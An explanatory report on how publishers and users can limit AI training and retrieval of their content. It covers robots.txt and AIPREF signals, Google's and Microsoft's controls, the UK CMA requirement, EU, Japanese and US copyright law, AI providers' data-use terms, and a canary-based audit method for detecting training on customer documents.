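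Summarizing the pool article is not training, and version 08 excludes summaries from search. A summary instead falls under AI Use, which the newspaper's line does not mention, so the preference is "unknown" and the company can choose its own default. The editors could close this gap by adding "ai-use=n". Because search takes priority, a search engine could still let a generative model read the article to rank it, but the search permission would not cover showing the summary.

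Excerpts are harder to classify. A search engine might print one sentence from the article, "The pool will reopen on 12 May", above the link. That would have met version 05's condition because the sentence is verbatim. Version 08 requires that excerpts help users judge whether a result is relevant. This one does, but it also fully answers the user's question. An editor would see it as a replacement for the article, while a search company would see the sort of excerpt it has shown for years. The newer test matches the publishers' worry more closely, but it is harder to apply because it depends on what the excerpt is for.

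The hardest case is a company that trains a low-rank adapter on the article. On a narrow reading of version 08, the company has not modified the model's learned parameters, because the original ones stay the same. The use would then fall under AI Use at most, since the article passed through the model as input, and the newspaper's line leaves AI Use unknown. On a broader reading, the adapted model is also a generative model, and the company used the article to set some of its learned parameters, so "train-ai=n" forbids this use.

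The broader reading seems better, because the adapter affects the model's answers just as a change to the original parameters would, but the text doesn't require it. Version 06 used the word "refinement", which covers an adapter much more clearly. Keller and Thomson's new wording defines ordinary training more exactly but makes it less certain whether adapters count. It plainly covers test-time updates, including those a system discards after one session.

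Small syntax errors can also cancel a preference. If an editor writes "train-ai=no" instead of "train-ai=n", the software must treat the answer as unknown. This mistake is easy to make because Cloudflare's line reads "ai-train=no", which also reverses the words of the label. A capital letter in a label makes the whole statement unreadable. When two valid statements conflict, the stricter one applies by default, so if a photographer refuses training in a picture's metadata and a newspaper allows it, the refusal would apply.

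### One token for training

Existing crawlers have no reason to understand a "Content-Usage" line. Google's software, for example, discards lines in robots.txt that it does not recognise, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a draft to the IETF that avoids the problem by reusing the kind of line every crawler already reads. The publisher writes an ordinary group of rules but puts a "policy token" where the name of a crawler would normally go:

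```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /advertise/
```

For the newspaper, this would refuse training on every page except those for advertisers. As usual in robots.txt, the longest matching path decides. Here, "Disallow" states a preference against using a page for training, and "Allow" states a preference in favour. Unlike elsewhere in the file, they do not control whether a crawler may fetch the page.

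A group addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk never matches the token, so the newspaper's existing "Allow: /" is not consent to training. Likewise, a site that turns away every crawler with "Disallow: /" has not expressed this shared preference. The newspaper's entries for GPTBot and Google-Extended don't express it either, though the companies that defined those names may still act on them. To express the preference, the editors would have to add the new group themselves.

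Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day of Kelley's submission. According to Rijo, Microsoft will honour the token from 1 February 2027 as it crawls pages, and OpenAI aims to do so within months. Google added a note about its plans to its crawler documentation and, Rijo reports, intends to begin in early 2027. Anthropic has started work on supporting the token but has given no date. Editors would no longer have to find each new training crawler and add it by name, at least for these four companies.

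Southern (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* that the companies are handling the line differently. Google is the clearest case. According to Sasson, it will treat the line as a block on Google-Extended, an older label. Blocking Google-Extended also blocks grounding in the Gemini apps and, as PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* explains, in Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses. A newspaper that adds the line to refuse training will therefore also disappear from the web sources that Gemini uses to answer questions.

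Google's reading is convenient for the company because it already has systems that act on Google-Extended. It also gives extra protection to a publisher who wants to refuse both uses. But Kelley's token takes its meaning from the AIPREF definition of training, and version 08 classifies feeding a retrieved article to a model as AI Use, not training. The same three lines will therefore refuse only training at a company that follows the definition, but both uses at Google. An editor who wants Gemini to cite the paper but not be trained on it cannot use this token to tell Google so.

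Cooper points out that Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit an individual draft, people submit more than 1,000 a year, and the AIPREF group may or may not adopt this one. She adds that its status may not matter once the largest AI and search companies support it. A widely used signal could then settle what a training preference means while the group is still discussing the wording.

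Cooper mainly criticizes the token for what it leaves out. There is no matching token for search, although the two companies that account for nearly the whole search market support this one and could have made "search yes, training no" easy to declare. Meanwhile, the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, where models draw on pages as they answer. The companies have agreed on how to express a preference about training, which the group had the least left to argue about.

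That criticism is fair, though a simple way to refuse training still helps sites that now maintain long lists of crawlers. Because the token borrows its definition from the vocabulary, it also leaves open whether adapters are covered. A company could train a low-rank adapter on the newspaper's archive in 2027, leave the original model unchanged and claim that it had respected the line.

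## Does a rule about training or search reach AI-generated answers?

A company can use the newspaper's reporting to answer readers' questions without training anything, even an adapter. If someone asks Google when the town's swimming pool reopens, an AI Overview can state the date above the ordinary results, using an article that Google's usual crawler collected for the search index. According to PPC Land's summary of Google's explanation to site owners, Google's core ranking systems select relevant pages from the index, and its AI systems then review specific information in those pages to write a response. The model may also send out several related queries at once, which Google calls query fan-out. For a question about a weedy lawn, it might search separately for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

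Nearly all of this process is search. It uses the same crawler, index and ranking as a list of links, and answering doesn't change the model's parameters. The newspaper's permission for search therefore seems to cover every step before the answer is written, and its refusal of training doesn't seem to cover any step. But publishers object mainly to the written answer, because it can replace a visit to their site.

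PPC Land cites a February 2026 study of 300,000 keywords by Ahrefs, a search analytics company. The click-through rate of top-ranking pages was 58% lower when an AI Overview appeared. In the company's April 2025 figures, it was 34.5% lower. This is a correlation, and some of the gap may come from the kinds of questions for which Google shows an overview. Google says in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that people search more often with these features and that it has put more links inside the answers. Both could be true, because people can search more and still visit fewer pages per search.

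### Labels that followed products

The newspaper's block on Google-Extended keeps the pool article out of the Gemini app's answers but not out of AI Overviews. The two services look much alike to a reader, because each can answer a question with a paragraph based on the newspaper's page. But Google applies the block by product, and it counts AI Overviews as part of Search.

Publishers who objected to AI Overviews had to use older search controls. According to Google's January 2026 statement *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, its controls for featured snippets (the boxed excerpts above some results) and image previews also apply to AI Overviews. But a page that forbids excerpts also loses its preview text in ordinary results. Google added that any new control had to avoid "breaking Search" and be simple enough for site owners to use at scale.

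Microsoft instead reused NoArchive, an older tag that tells search engines not to show stored copies of a page. In September 2023 it announced that Bing Chat, later renamed Copilot, would neither answer from pages with this tag nor link to them, and that it would not train its generative models on them. The pages stayed in ordinary Bing results. Publishers could therefore stay in search while opting out of AI answers, almost three years before Google began testing a similar choice. But the change also applied to publishers who had used the tag for other reasons. A newspaper that added it in 2010 to hide outdated copies of its stories dropped out of Bing's AI answers, perhaps without noticing.

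The NoArchive tag loses this second meaning on 1 March 2027. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* that the shared robots.txt line Microsoft wants sites to use instead covers only training. A publisher that relied on NoArchive to stay out of Copilot's answers therefore needs another way to do so.

### The UK requirement

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) requires Google to give publishers effective controls to prevent content collected for search from being used to train or ground its generative AI. The rule covers AI features in Search as well as products outside it, such as the Gemini assistant. The CMA imposed the rule on 3 June 2026 through its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It was the first rule imposed on Google since the CMA designated the company as having "strategic market status" in general search in October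 2025, which allows the CMA to set such rules.

Most of the rule took effect on 3 December 2026, including the duty to let publishers withhold whole directories of a site from grounding in Search. Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer the same control for single pages. The rule applies only to answers that Google shows to people in the UK. Google may not rank a site lower for using the controls, or get around a refusal by acquiring the same content from other sources.

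The CMA's rule names techniques, and the consultation showed how easily a company could switch to a different one. The CMA first proposed to cover grounding but not training inside Search. Its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), records an objection from publishers including the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and DMG Media that if they refused grounding, Google could fine-tune its search model on their articles and answer from that instead. In the newspaper example, the reader would get the same date either way. The CMA then extended the rule to training inside Search, including fine-tuning.

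It also requires Google to make the controls "evolve in an appropriate way" as its AI services change. This clause lets the CMA deal with an adapter or a trained cache without new legislation, though it leaves Google and the CMA to argue over what is appropriate.

Many publishers also wanted separate controls for training, grounding and fine-tuning, because they might make a different choice for each. Several wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, because they feared that a publisher who felt obliged to appear in the prominent AI Overviews would have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA saw no convincing case for more detailed controls at this stage.

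### What Google's new control does

On the day of the CMA's decision, Google began testing a new setting in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, with some UK sites, and it plans to offer the setting worldwide. A site that opts out no longer appears in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the AI Overviews in Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles. Google's systems are also not allowed to use its pages as input for answers in these features.

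In February a senior Google executive called such controls a "huge engineering project", according to PPC Land. But in March Google announced that it was already developing them, and the CMA inferred from this that the burden was unlikely to be high, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*.

According to Google's help page for the setting, *Search generative AI control*, Google includes every site unless its owner opts out. The setting doesn't affect training, for which the page refers site owners to Google-Extended. Google may still use an excluded site's content to improve Search generally, for example to understand the language of queries. A newspaper that wants to refuse both training and AI answers at Google therefore needs an entry in robots.txt and a setting in its Search Console account. Other companies' crawlers can't read the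 Search Console setting.

| Control at Google | What it stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended in robots.txt | Gemini training, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | AI Overviews, AI Mode and ordinary results |
| Search generative AI control | Links to the site and answers from its pages in Search's AI features | Training, grounding in the Gemini app and ordinary results |
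| Snippet controls | Excerpts in ordinary results and in AI Overviews | The plain link in ordinary results |
| "Noindex" tag | Every appearance in Google Search | Crawling, since Google has to read the page to find the tag |

Google also warns that content from other sites will remain in its AI features and may look similar to the excluded site's. Opting out therefore gives a newspaper less leverage over ordinary news. Google can still take the pool's reopening date from the council's website, so the newspaper loses its link while readers still get the answer. A report that only the newspaper has, such as an investigation into the pool's finances, gives it more leverage, though another site may rewrite the story. The ban on acquiring content from other sources would plainly apply if Google bought copies of the newspaper's articles from an archive, but whether it covers an independent rewrite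 of the same facts is much less clear.

The CMA expects the controls to put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google. Rightsholders' reaction has been guarded, judging by the title of the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*. Publishers also need data to decide whether to opt out. In June, Google's new reports showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, but PPC Land found no sign of click figures in them. Without those figures, a publisher that knows 40,000 people saw an answer based on its articles can't tell whether opting out would lose it 4,000 visits or 40. The CMA's rule requires detailed figures on how users engage with the content.

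### Pages fetched because a user asked

An assistant can also open a page during a conversation, without using a search index. A reader might give ChatGPT the address of the pool article and ask for the date, or an agent might check the newspaper's site while planning a family's weekend. OpenAI makes these visits under the name ChatGPT-User, which is separate from GPTBot and from OAI-SearchBot, the crawler for its search index. Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, uses the name Perplexity-User for the same kind of visit.

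OpenAI tells site owners that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a user starts the visit. Perplexity and Google give the same reason for why their user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic lets sites block its Claude-User fetcher through robots.txt. If the newspaper added an entry for each of these fetchers, some would work and others probably wouldn't.

The companies that ignore the file have a reasonable argument. The robots.txt standard covers crawlers, which it describes as automatic clients. Neither a web browser nor a screen reader checks the file when someone asks for a page. A blind reader who asks an assistant to read out the pool article is doing what any other reader does, and it would be odd for the newspaper to be able to allow one kind of reading software and forbid another. A ban on helper software would also affect people who need a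 translation.

The argument is weaker when the user never chose the newspaper. A user who pastes in an address has picked a page, but when a user asks "When does the pool reopen?", the software decides which sites to open, perhaps a dozen of them. That is close to what a search engine does, except that the software visits the sites after the question is asked. A browser displays the page with its advertisements and the newspaper's name at the top, while an assistant may return one sentence. If every question can justify a fetch, the argument that the user asked could cover most of the traffic that publishers want to control.

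A better dividing line is whether the user selected the page. The September draft of the AIPREF vocabulary comes close to this, because its AI Use category excludes works that the user directly provides. A web address pasted into a chat is still a borderline case, because the user provides only the address and the company's software fetches the work.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of ignoring robots.txt and, when a site blocked its declared fetchers, visiting disguised as an ordinary browser. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all bots, asked Perplexity about them and received details of their content. Perplexity denied the accusation, attributed much of the traffic to someone else, and argued that an assistant acting for a user is not a bot in the usual sense. The dispute shows why publishers find it hard to enforce a rule that depends on who asked for a page,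 since their servers receive the request but not the conversation that led to it.

On its own, robots.txt has had little legal force in the US. In December 2025, Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring the file. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A publisher that wants to keep crawlers out has to block them at its server or put its articles behind a login.

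### The EU's mining exception and the dolphin article

EU copyright law has an exception for "text and data mining", which the 2019 copyright directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns and trends (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Article 4 of the directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for this purpose unless the rightsholder has reserved the right to refuse. For online content, the reservation must be machine-readable.

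The definition combines a technique (automated analysis) with an aim (generating information). Training fits it fairly well, because the parameters record patterns in the text. Retrieval fits less well. An assistant that reads the pool article and replies "12 May" has generated information with an automated technique, so a literal reader could include it. But it has only repeated a statement from one article, without finding a pattern or trend. If retrieval is mining, companies may copy articles for it until the publisher opts out. If it isn't, they need some other justification for any copying that the law restricts, even when the publisher has not opted out.

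*Like Company v Google* is the first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complains that Google's chatbot reproduced its articles between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on a right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over the "online use" of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, published his opinion on 3 November 2026. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate.

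The EU Court of Justice's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises Advocate General Szpunar's advice. He regards the questions on training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles and because training is not an online use of them. He adds that the mining exception generally permits training anyway. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to opt out, and even a clause in a site's terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. A company that trains AI models must also avoid obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries.

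Szpunar proposes a different test for retrieval because he does treat it as an online use. Under his test, whether retrieval infringes the publisher's right to control copying depends on whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. It also depends on whether the answer merely reports facts or reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is liable if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them.

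Retrieval can therefore infringe even if nobody trains on the article. If the opinion stands, the newspaper could object to a chatbot that retells its feature on the pool's history almost paragraph by paragraph, but not to the sentence "The pool reopens on 12 May", because the right does not give publishers a monopoly on news. The second factor counts the loss of a reader only when the article's wording or presentation causes it, so it is narrower than a general test of market effect. A chatbot that retells every fact in its own words could replace the article entirely and still be lawful.

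Another difficulty is that AI answers can include invented details, as Like Company's own evidence shows. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the company's sites had published an article about a singer's plan to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini for a summary, it described a special pool of 25 by 15 by 5 metres and environmental objections to its construction, none of which was in the article. Szpunar thought that this example probably fails his test, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented his opinion as bad news for Google. An invented summary copies little from the article, even if it embarrasses the site it mentions. The UK rule deals with this harm more directly, since Google must take reasonable steps to attribute content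 accurately and explain how it measures the factual accuracy of its answers.

### Has a publisher that leaves its articles open agreed?

Google argued that publishers who leave articles freely accessible have implicitly licensed chatbots to reuse them. Szpunar rejected this because the same Google bots serve search and the chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may damage its place in search results. Not blocking them is therefore poor evidence of consent. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, considers this reason important.

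Schrepel, who writes on competition law, argues that this undermines another part of the opinion, where Szpunar says that publishers who can block scraping and sue over recognisable answers have a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need news. According to Schrepel, a publisher that walks away from a deal may lose the search engine that brings most of its readers, while the chatbot can base its answer on another site. He adds that Szpunar cites none of the five competition authorities that have examined this market since 2020.

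Schrepel's argument is convincing for regional news, but it is weaker for the Gemini app than for AI Overviews. Sites can refuse the Gemini app through Google-Extended, whereas they had no separate way to refuse AI Overviews until the new Search Console control. Small publishers still face the problem that Google can easily use someone else's article.

Scholars also disagree about the law that Szpunar applied. In *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, a March post on his blog *TechnoLlama*, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz argued that retrieval is close to an ordinary online search and needs a separate analysis from training. He noted that Advocate General Szpunar had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" (retrieval-augmented generation) interchangeably at the hearing. Szpunar's published opinion separates them. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026),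 a Google-funded study that Guadamuz worked on, argues that retrieved summaries fall outside the press publishers' right when they paraphrase content within "very short extracts", which the right does not cover. In *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025), Dornis and Lucchi are more favourable to rightsholders, arguing that AI outputs offered through public interfaces may count as communication to the public.

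The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* focuses more on the court's choice of words. It warns that an ambiguous description of a fast-moving technology could deprive society of some of the benefits of AI, and that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy that favours foreign multinationals. Szpunar's test for answers would partly avoid the first danger, because a judge can compare an answer with an article without knowing how the model produced it. But the requirement of "online use" still depends on technique. If a company trains an adapter on an article and uses it only to answer questions about that article, this still looks like training, which Szpunar places outside the right. A court would have to decide whether to look at the adapter or only at its answers.

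### Japan's test of enjoyment

Japan's Copyright Act has had a broader exception since 2019. Article 30-4 lets people use a work in any way necessary if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. The uses it lists include data analysis. For example, a company that trains a spam filter on a million letters is studying their patterns, and nobody reads the letters for pleasure or interest. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

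In March 2024 a subcommittee advising Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained how this applies to retrieval. If a company builds its index in order to output all or part of the creative expression in the stored works, it intends people to enjoy them, and Article 30-4 does not cover the copying. Article 47-5 may then apply. It allows minor uses of published works that accompany services such as search or data analysis, again unless they unreasonably harm the owner. Whether a use is minor depends partly on how much of the work appears, both in absolute terms and as a proportion of the whole.

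If an assistant's makers intend it to display passages from the newspaper's pool article, they would need to rely on Article 47-5, or get permission if the passages are more than minor. The makers of a system that outputs only the date could probably rely on Article 30-4. But the same index can support both kinds of answer. A company could claim that it only wanted facts while its assistant regularly repeats the newspaper's sentences, so a court would have to infer the purpose from how the system behaves.

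Japan's rule has worked well for a technique that was not in commercial use when legislators wrote it. Officials did not need a new category because they could ask what people would ultimately receive. The line between minor and excessive use remains open to dispute. The newspapers Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi sued Perplexity in Tokyo in August 2025 over its use of their articles.

### Fair use in the United States

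The United States has no copyright exception specifically for text and data mining. Courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing its purpose and character, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. When they assess purpose and character, they ask, among other things, whether the use is transformative, meaning it adds something new with a different purpose.

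In May 2025 the US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, which also discusses retrieval. It considered retrieval less likely to be transformative when the aim is to summarize or shorten the retrieved works, such as news articles, rather than to link to them. The Office thus treated search engines and answer engines differently even when they copy the same page in the same way. Courts need not follow the report.

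Condé Nast, The Atlantic, the Guardian and other publishers sued Cohere, an AI company whose Command models can retrieve news articles. One of their claims was over answers they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere asked a federal court in New York to dismiss that claim, arguing that the summaries merely reported facts in a different form. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon allowed the claim to proceed because the publishers had plausibly alleged that the summaries also copied protected expression. She did not decide whether fair use would excuse the copying.

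The American approach can cover any new technique, because the market factor does not depend on how a company made the answer. It is also the slowest to give publishers certainty, because a company learns whether its use was fair only after litigation. Like Szpunar, McMahon left anyone free to repeat facts. The table applies the main rules to two answers about the pool.

| Rule | What it turns on | "The pool reopens on 12 May" | A close retelling of the newspaper's feature |
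|---|---|---|---|
| Google-Extended | The product that gives the answer | Refusable in the Gemini app but not in AI Overviews | The same |
| UK requirement | Whether Google's generative AI uses the page | The publisher can refuse | The publisher can refuse |
| Szpunar's proposed test | Access, and whether the article's expression can replace the original | Free if access was lawful | Infringes the press publishers' right |
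| Japanese law | The purpose of the output, and the amount shown | Probably allowed | Needs permission if more than minor |
| US fair use | Purpose, amount and market effect, among other factors | Free, because copyright does not protect facts | Open to challenge, with fair use as a possible defence |

Copyright rules based on purpose or effect have handled retrieval better than labels tied to a product or an old tag. But they don't give the newspaper control over short factual answers, which may reduce its visits the most. The UK requirement gives it that control, but only over Google's use of its search content in answers shown in the UK, and only until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA extends it.

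## What does a promise not to train on your data still allow?

A publisher that suspects a chatbot of copying can compare the chatbot's answer with its own article. People who type their own information into an AI system usually get only a promise such as "we do not train on your data", and they cannot see whether it is kept, because any training would happen on the provider's computers.

Suppose the supplier of the clinic's booking software builds its assistant on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and one of the clinic's patients at home asks that AI company's chatbot about her back pain. These AI companies promise different things to business customers, such as the supplier, and to consumers, such as the patient.

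### Business terms and consumer terms

By default, OpenAI does not use business customers' inputs or outputs "for training or improving our models", according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. The May 2025 version of its standard contract is stricter, allowing OpenAI to use customers' content only as necessary to provide the services, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI may not use the content to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. This suits the clinic better than a ban on training alone, because an adapter or a set of test questions that helped OpenAI build its next product would also "develop or improve" the services.

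Anthropic similarly does not train on business inputs and outputs unless the customer allows it, according to the business version of its help page *Is my data used for model training?*. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business can give that permission for everything it submits by switching on one setting. Google stated in April 2025 that, for its Workspace office software, it would not use chats or uploaded files in the Gemini app to train "generative AI models". Read alone, that phrase does not cover models that only sort or score text.

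Consumers start from a weaker position. OpenAI may train on their ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and the opt-out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user's setting allows it. Google lists purposes that include improving its services, developing new ones and personalising them, and it extends all of these to the generative models behind the services. This list seems to exclude few, if any, uses of the question asked by the patient at home.

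The table shows what the three providers may still do with data, even with a promise not to train on it. The examples come from different companies, and none applies to all three.

| Use | Business customers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring | OpenAI logs prompts and answers for up to 30 days by default | Google uses chats to protect itself and its users, with human reviewers, even when the user has switched activity saving off |
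| Feedback | Anthropic may train on a conversation that a user rates | OpenAI may train on the whole rated conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Evaluation | OpenAI uses the test data that customers choose to share | Google uses chats to measure performance |
| Safety classifiers | Anthropic keeps their results even under a zero-retention agreement | Anthropic may train safety models on flagged chats |
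| Product improvement | OpenAI needs the customer's explicit agreement | Google may turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services, whatever the activity setting |
| Memory | OpenAI stores some conversations until the customer deletes them | OpenAI lets ChatGPT save memories, except in Temporary Chat |
| Customer-specific tuning | OpenAI reserves a custom model for the customer that ordered it | Google personalises its services with the user's data |

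Most of these uses are defensible. A company that never looked for abuse would make fraud easier, and a clinic that pays for a custom model wants the provider to train on its data. But several of these uses change a model's parameters. Companies can train their main model on feedback, and they also train safety classifiers (models that flag dangerous requests). A patient who has switched training off and then asks how many sleeping pills are too many might set off such a classifier, and Anthropic could then use her chat to train the models its safety team relies on.

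Feedback is the easiest route to overlook. A receptionist who clicks "thumbs up" under a helpful reply probably thinks she is rating only that reply. But Anthropic then stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It first unlinks the conversation from the user and customer accounts, but this doesn't remove a patient's name typed into the chat. Anthropic understandably keeps the conversation, since a thumbs-up is useless without the text it refers to. Still, the receptionist has waived a promise made to the clinic about a patient's information. The owner of a business account can switch the rating buttons off, and a clinic should probably do so.

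A related clause in OpenAI's business contract lets OpenAI use feedback "without restriction or compensation". The clause is harmless if "feedback" means only product suggestions, such as a better menu, but if it includes the conversation surrounding a rated response, it removes much of the protection that the contract gives to customer content.

### From a rated conversation to a changed model

Providers improve chatbots partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) describes the data for this training as records with four parts: a document d, a question q, an answer y and a rating f. Suppose a receptionist attaches a patient's letter (d) and asks when the patient can come in (q). The assistant answers, "Any afternoon, but not Tuesday mornings, when she has psychotherapy" (y). The receptionist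 clicks "thumbs up", so f = 1.

The provider first trains a *reward model*, a separate model that reads a record and outputs a score R for the answer. To compare the score with the rating, a formula turns it into a probability that a person would approve:

```
p = 1 / (1 + e^(−R))
loss = −ln(p) if f = 1,  −ln(1 − p) if f = 0
```

If the reward model gives the receptionist's record a score of 0, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training raises the score for answers like this one. At a score of 2, p is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

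The provider then uses the reward model to tune the chatbot. The chatbot writes new answers to logged questions, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier self:

```
maximise: average R − β × (distance from the original model)
```

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have changed, and β determines how much weight that change gets. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01 with one algorithm and 0.04 with another.

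This training teaches the chatbot what kind of answer earns approval. Unlike fine-tuning on a text, it may never make the chatbot practise reproducing the receptionist's conversation. A provider could say, with some truth, that it tuned the chatbot on scores and not on customers' chats, although the scores come from a model that learned from those chats.

### When the provider drops the document and keeps the answer

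Some providers exclude documents from this process. For example, Anthropic's feedback data leaves out raw content from connectors, which let Claude read files in services such as Google Drive. It may still include content that someone copies into the conversation.

If the letter in the example came through a connector, Anthropic would leave it out of its training data. But its policy covers the entire related conversation, including the assistant's answer. That answer names the day and the reason, so the letter's most sensitive fact appears to stay in the record. The exclusion works better when the answer is only "Wednesday at three", without the reason.

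Chen and colleagues classify training on the question, answer and rating as compliant, and training that includes the document as a violation. That line is sensible for an experiment, but I doubt many patients would draw it there, and a customer whose contract covers outputs as well as inputs doesn't have to accept it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's default promises to businesses cover both, so neither company may train on the letter or the answer unless somebody opts in or rates the chat. A promise that covered only "your documents" would protect the letter but still allow training on the answer.

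Providers also have an engineering reason to keep the document. Suppose an assistant, working from the newspaper's article, answers that the pool reopens on 12 May. That answer deserves a good rating only if the article supports it. If the record includes the article, the reward model can learn to favour answers that match their source. Otherwise it has only the confident answer and the user's approving click to learn from. Chen and colleagues call this a structural tension between collecting little data and building a model that sticks to its sources.

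### Planting a signal to catch a violation

The three Google researchers investigated whether an outsider could detect that a provider had trained on documents after promising not to. Their auditor opens ordinary accounts and plants a *behavioral canary*, a behavior the model should acquire only if it was trained on the documents.

The auditor uploads a realistic document containing a rare marker, such as "Protocol Marker" followed by random characters. The auditor then asks a question and instructs the chatbot to insert a particular string, such as ZXYPRKLMQST, if the marker appears in the document. The auditor tends to rate answers containing the string higher. If the provider trains on the documents along with the answers and ratings, the reward model should learn to prefer the string when the marker is present, and the chatbot should pick up some of that preference.

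Later the auditor takes new documents, makes a copy of each with the marker added, and compares how likely the model is to produce the string m in the two cases:

```
s = average of [ log p(m | document with marker) − log p(m | document without marker) ]
```

A score near zero means that the marker makes no difference.

Chen and colleagues simulated providers and did not audit any commercial service. They trained 100 small models on each of two collections, one of questions about documents and the other of meeting summaries. Half of the models in each group trained with the documents and half without. The planted records made up 1% of the training data.

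| Result | Document questions | Meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.756 | 0.762 |
| Violating models detected, with 10% false alarms | 67% | 60% |
| Preference in the reward model | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Preference left in the chatbot (s) | 0.08 | 0.12 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen violating model scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottom rows show why the test is only moderately good. The reward model learned a strong preference, but the chatbot kept only 17% to 23% of it, partly because of the penalty for drifting. A score of 0.08 means the marker made the string only about 8% more likely. Some violating models showed a clear signal, while others looked exactly like compliant ones.

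The experiment shows that this kind of training can leave a trace that an outsider can measure, even when the model performs no worse. When the researchers planted nothing, the test did no better than chance, as it should. The uncertainty is wide, though, with an interval from 33% to 77% around the 67% figure for document questions.

An auditor would also need to consider how common violations are, because that affects how many alarms are correct. In the experiment, half the models were violators, and 87% of alarms were correct. If only 50 of 1,000 providers broke their promise, the test would flag about 34 of them and 95 of the honest companies, at the rates for document questions. Only about one alarm in four would then be correct.

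A real audit would face further obstacles. The 1% refers to records that survive the provider's filtering, and the signal had almost vanished at 0.1%. Published training sets of this kind have held between about 31,000 and 144,000 records, so 1% would mean roughly 300 to 1,400 planted conversations. A determined regulator could plant that many, but current commercial sets may be much bigger. The auditor also needs the service to reveal the probability of each token, which some of OpenAI's and Google's interfaces currently do. Without those probabilities, the auditor would have to sample a great many answers to detect such a small difference.

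A legal obstacle may be worse. The method depends on ratings, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic, rating a conversation can itself permit training on it. A positive result might therefore show a use that the auditor had authorised. Anthropic's connector exclusion would be a better rule to test. An auditor could keep the marker in a connected file, rate the chat, and test whether the file had affected the model anyway. Even then, the method would miss the receptionist's case, because the researchers' compliant models also trained on the answers. A negative result would not clear a provider either, since the method missed at least a third of the simulated violators.

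### Why memorised text is a poor clue

The older way to detect training is *membership inference*, which tests whether a model predicts a particular text suspiciously well. It suits fine-tuning, where training directly lowers the model's loss on that text. A model fine-tuned on the newspaper's article may assign its exact wording a higher probability than the wording of a similar article that wasn't in the training data.

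Reinforcement learning leaves much less evidence for an auditor to find. The document is in the prompt and only the answer is rewarded, so nothing pushes the model to predict the document's words. Chen and colleagues tested this by hiding a random ten-token string in documents and checking whether violating models later assigned it a higher probability. The AUROC was 0.537 (interval 0.412 to 0.658), which is no better than guessing. At a 10% false alarm rate, the test caught 10% of the violating models.

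This comparison used 30 models of each kind and a single kind of planted text, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning never causes memorisation. A model might well memorise a distinctive phrase that appeared in many highly rated answers. But passing a memorisation test shows little about whether a provider used customers' documents to tune its chatbot.

### Promising to keep nothing

A provider can avoid many of these questions by promising not to keep the data. Under *zero data retention*, OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). A promise about what remains on the provider's machines holds up better than a list of permitted purposes, because the provider can't stretch a purpose such as "improving the service" to cover data it no longer has.

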